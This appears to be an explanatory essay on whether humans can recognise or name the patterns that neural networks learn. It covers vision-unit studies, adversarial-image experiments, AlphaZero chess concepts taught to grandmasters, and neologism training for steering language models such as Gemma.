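A pattern may have no name because nobody has described it yet, in which case careful study should produce one. It may also be unnamed because people can't perceive it well enough to describe it, and they might then need long training or might never learn it at all. In the best-documented case of success, researchers named the pattern that InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to.

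### How the high-low frequency detectors got their name

Researchers found the fifteen units unexpectedly while working systematically through the network's early layers. Synthetic pictures and photographs first suggested that the units respond to a contrast between fine and coarse detail. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the researchers then made sets of deliberately varied pictures for a unit to check whether it also responded to something else. The contrast appeared in all of them.

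The weights provided a separate check. The detectors' strongest inputs come from two groups of units in the layer before, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Every detector uses the same two groups and differs only in how it arranges them. A simplified detector for fine detail on the left computes

a = max(0, F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left)

where F and C measure fine and coarse texture on each side, from 0 to 1. Fine detail on the left and coarse on the right gives 2. An image that is fine all over gives 0, and so does one that is coarse all over. If the two sides are swapped, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The unit therefore responds to a change in the level of detail and not to any one texture.

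The two groups might still have detected particular textures, such as feathers, instead of fineness in general. To test this, the researchers combined each group into a single direction and showed the network artificial patterns of varying fineness and orientation. One direction responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Eight of the twenty units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors help to detect boundaries, usually regardless of which side is the fine one. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet have similar units, all about 30 per cent of the way through the network.

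The new name was easy to learn because anyone who can tell fine detail from coarse can look for a boundary between the two. Units in later layers may be harder, because researchers must guess what a unit detects before they can draw patterns to test it, and a guess is easier to check when the inputs are as simple as fine and coarse texture.

### Learning from examples and from sentences

In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested recognition and description separately. They used ImageNet photographs that two networks trained without labels, SeLa and MoCo, had each sorted into 3,000 groups.

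Participants saw ten photographs from a group and then two new ones, and chose which of the two belonged to the group. In another version, a written description replaced the ten photographs. The wrong photograph could usually come from anywhere outside the group, but in a harder version it came from the most similar other group.

The researchers also measured how closely each group matched ImageNet's labels:

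purity = 1 − H / log 1,000

Here H is the entropy of the labels in the group, which grows as the photographs spread over more labels. Purity is 1 if all the photographs share one label, 0.67 if they are spread evenly over ten labels, and 0.33 if they are spread evenly over a hundred. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the groups. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Network | Purity | Ten examples | Written description | Ten examples, similar alternative |
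|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 55.3 |
| SeLa | 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 71.8 |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 72.2 |
| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 56.8 |
| MoCo | 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 74.8 |

People recognised groups of medium purity almost as easily as ImageNet's own classes, on which they scored 99 per cent. One such group consisted of images of babies. ImageNet has no label for babies, so the most common label in the group was "bassinet".

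People seem to recognise the patterns in MoCo's least pure groups better than they can describe them. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer in about 80 per cent of trials with examples and 57 per cent with a description. Part of this gap came from poorly chosen descriptions, since accuracy with descriptions rose from 78.3 to 83.7 per cent when a computer chose the most representative caption for each group. For SeLa's least pure groups, descriptions worked better than examples, because a phrase such as "low quality photo" can convey at once what ten assorted blurry pictures have in common.

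People did much worse when the alternative came from a similar group. Laina and colleagues suggest that the networks had divided the photographs too finely, into three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels. Some of these divisions are easy to describe, such as indoor and beach volleyball. Others may be arbitrary, or may depend on details that people would notice only after more practice. The study can't show which, because it was designed to measure what people grasp from a few examples or a sentence. When testing the descriptions, the researchers limited each participant to one question per group per day, so that nobody would learn the group from the questions.

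The groups also reflect a network's overall representation rather than single units, and single units may be harder to put into words. In 2026, Colin and colleagues asked people to describe individual features, and their descriptions agreed only moderately.

### Guessing how a network labels strange images

Images designed to fool networks are a harder test, since many have no obvious parts to describe. Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), the study that Buckner cites, had about 200 participants in most of its experiments. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74 per cent of the time. They also did better than chance on images resembling television static, which earlier researchers had called "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

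For most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants beat chance, but not by how much. With 48 labels to choose from, 88 per cent of participants beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's label for only 10 per cent of the images, compared with the 2 per cent expected from guessing. A participant needed only two matches out of 48 to count as beating chance. By this method, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would have seemed to agree with the network.

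Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were using simple cues to rule out the wrong labels. One image, which the network classified as a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess if none of the other labels suggests something orange or curved, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Across ten images with competing labels like these, agreement with the network was 28.5 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent when the alternatives were random. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

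They then made new static-like images that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18. Participants saw three of these images alongside photographs of the category that the network had assigned to one of them, and tried to pick that image. They scored no better than chance overall, and not significantly better than chance on any single image. Images that fooled nearly all of ten networks were no easier for people, so a pattern that many networks respond to can still mean nothing to an untrained viewer.

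These experiments tested what people see at first sight, without training them. One hint that practice might help comes from Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, where accuracy rose over the eight trials (a correlation of 0.79 between trial number and accuracy). But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, and each had a different label, so participants could have done better on later trials by ruling out images they had already matched, without learning anything about static. Zhou and Firestone left the effect of proper training as an open question.

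Some patterns are too faint to see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known altered photograph of a panda, because such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary monitor. Software could overcome this limit of screens and eyes by strengthening the pattern, but people might still not recognise anything in it. Dujmović and colleagues argue that, in general, the limits of eyesight can't be the main reason people and networks classify images differently. The same procedure produced some images on which people agreed with the network and others on which they didn't, and networks also make mistakes after changes to an object's colour or pose that anyone can see.

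People may also be slightly sensitive to patterns they can't report. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small changes designed to mislead networks also influence people. According to Dujmović and colleagues, the altered images that misled people in brief glimpses lowered their accuracy by less than 10 per cent. The effect is weak, but training might be able to build on this sensitivity.

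### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

The clearest success in teaching people a machine's concepts comes from chess, not vision. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes how Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, for concepts that human players lacked. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title, and all four learned them.

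Hewitt and colleagues call the concepts alien but learnable. In the terms used by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they were unfamiliar but not alien.

Only four players took part, and they were about as well prepared as any learners could be. Hewitt and colleagues consider that preparation important. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what lies just beyond their present ability, and suggest that AlphaZero's strategies were more likely to be within reach of champions. The equivalent learners for an obscure fabric texture might be textile experts, but most experiments on vision models have used members of the public recruited online.

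Chess also avoids the perceptual difficulty of visual features, which may depend on small differences across thousands of pixels. A chess board has 64 squares and every piece is in plain view, so a player who misses a concept can see the pieces but doesn't understand their significance.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. Each word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, and it should discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as their own. For example, researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would use a new word, "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from what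 people mean by sentiment.

One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe a new concept at whatever length it needs. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that a long description is awkward to use and hard to combine with other words, as English combines "house" and "boat". On this view new words are a convenience, and nothing in the reply suggests that people cannot understand a pattern that has no word.

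So far, tests of the idea have involved language models. Researchers add a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and adjust only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. In one test, Hewitt and colleagues used answers that Google's model Gemma had rated high or low to train a word for the kind of answer Gemma rates highly. When prompts asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for "extremely not" good answers. The high-rated example was effusive, and the low-rated one was a refusal. The researchers used the word to produce examples of the concept, which they then described in ordinary English.

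Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple behaviours, such as flattery and very short answers. On average, a word moved the language model Gemma 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. The researchers then questioned Gemma about each word, had a second model summarise its answers, and used the summary in place of the word. The summaries moved Gemma 83 per cent of the way on average, so they were often good descriptions. But for a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the figure was 103 per cent with the word and only 32 per cent with the summary.

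Some of Gemma's explanations worked on Gemma without making sense to people. For example, it gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request like this also shortened answers from Gemini, another Google model.

Other studies had similar results. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that new words changed a model's behaviour more effectively than a common method of retraining with the same data and settings. When asked what a new word meant, the model sometimes made up further words. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared trained words with English labels for the same traits. The English labels multiplied the odds of a reckless answer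 by at least 55, while the trained words multiplied them by 2 to 5 in the model Qwen and had no effect in Gemma.

### A label and an understanding

These studies measured whether a word can control a model, but none of them taught a person a word for a visual feature. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. For example, vision researchers have long had a precise label, 4e:55, for InceptionV1's best-known puzzling unit, but they still disagree about whether the unit detects cats and cars or a V shape.

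Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. People understand a set of observations when they have a shorter account that lets them reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but explains nothing. "High-low frequency" meets this standard fairly well, because someone who has never seen the fifteen units can use the phrase to predict which new images will excite them. A made-up word taught with nine photographs would meet it only if people could then apply the word correctly to new photographs. They would then have learned to recognise the pattern, even if they couldn't explain it.

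### Patterns that might resist both description and training

Many unnamed units need only a better description. If unit 4e:55 detects both cats and cars, listing the two is enough, and if it detects a V shape, "V shape" describes it. The high-low frequency detectors needed a new name, but it could be made from existing words. Some patterns seem hard to name only because software describes them badly. Laina and colleagues found groups of photographs that people could easily recognise as felt material or black circles, but their captioning program described them as "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee".

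People seem to need training to learn AlphaZero's concepts, and training might also help them tell apart the similar groups that Laina's participants confused. Nobody knows how many visual features people could recognise better with training, because the experiments on these features gave people a few examples and little or no chance to practise.

None of these studies has shown a pattern that people can neither learn to recognise nor name. The static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made come closest, but their participants had no training. There may also have been nothing to learn, since a network can mistakenly give noise a confident label. A convincing study would have to start with a feature that helps to classify new photographs. Researchers would strengthen the feature if it was faint, show people hundreds of examples with the correct answers, and then test them on new pairs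 of photographs with similar visible content.

If people scored 50 per cent on 400 such pairs, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so they would have learned to recognise the pattern in at most about one pair in ten. People with more relevant experience might still succeed, so researchers would need to test specialists before concluding that the pattern is beyond human perception.
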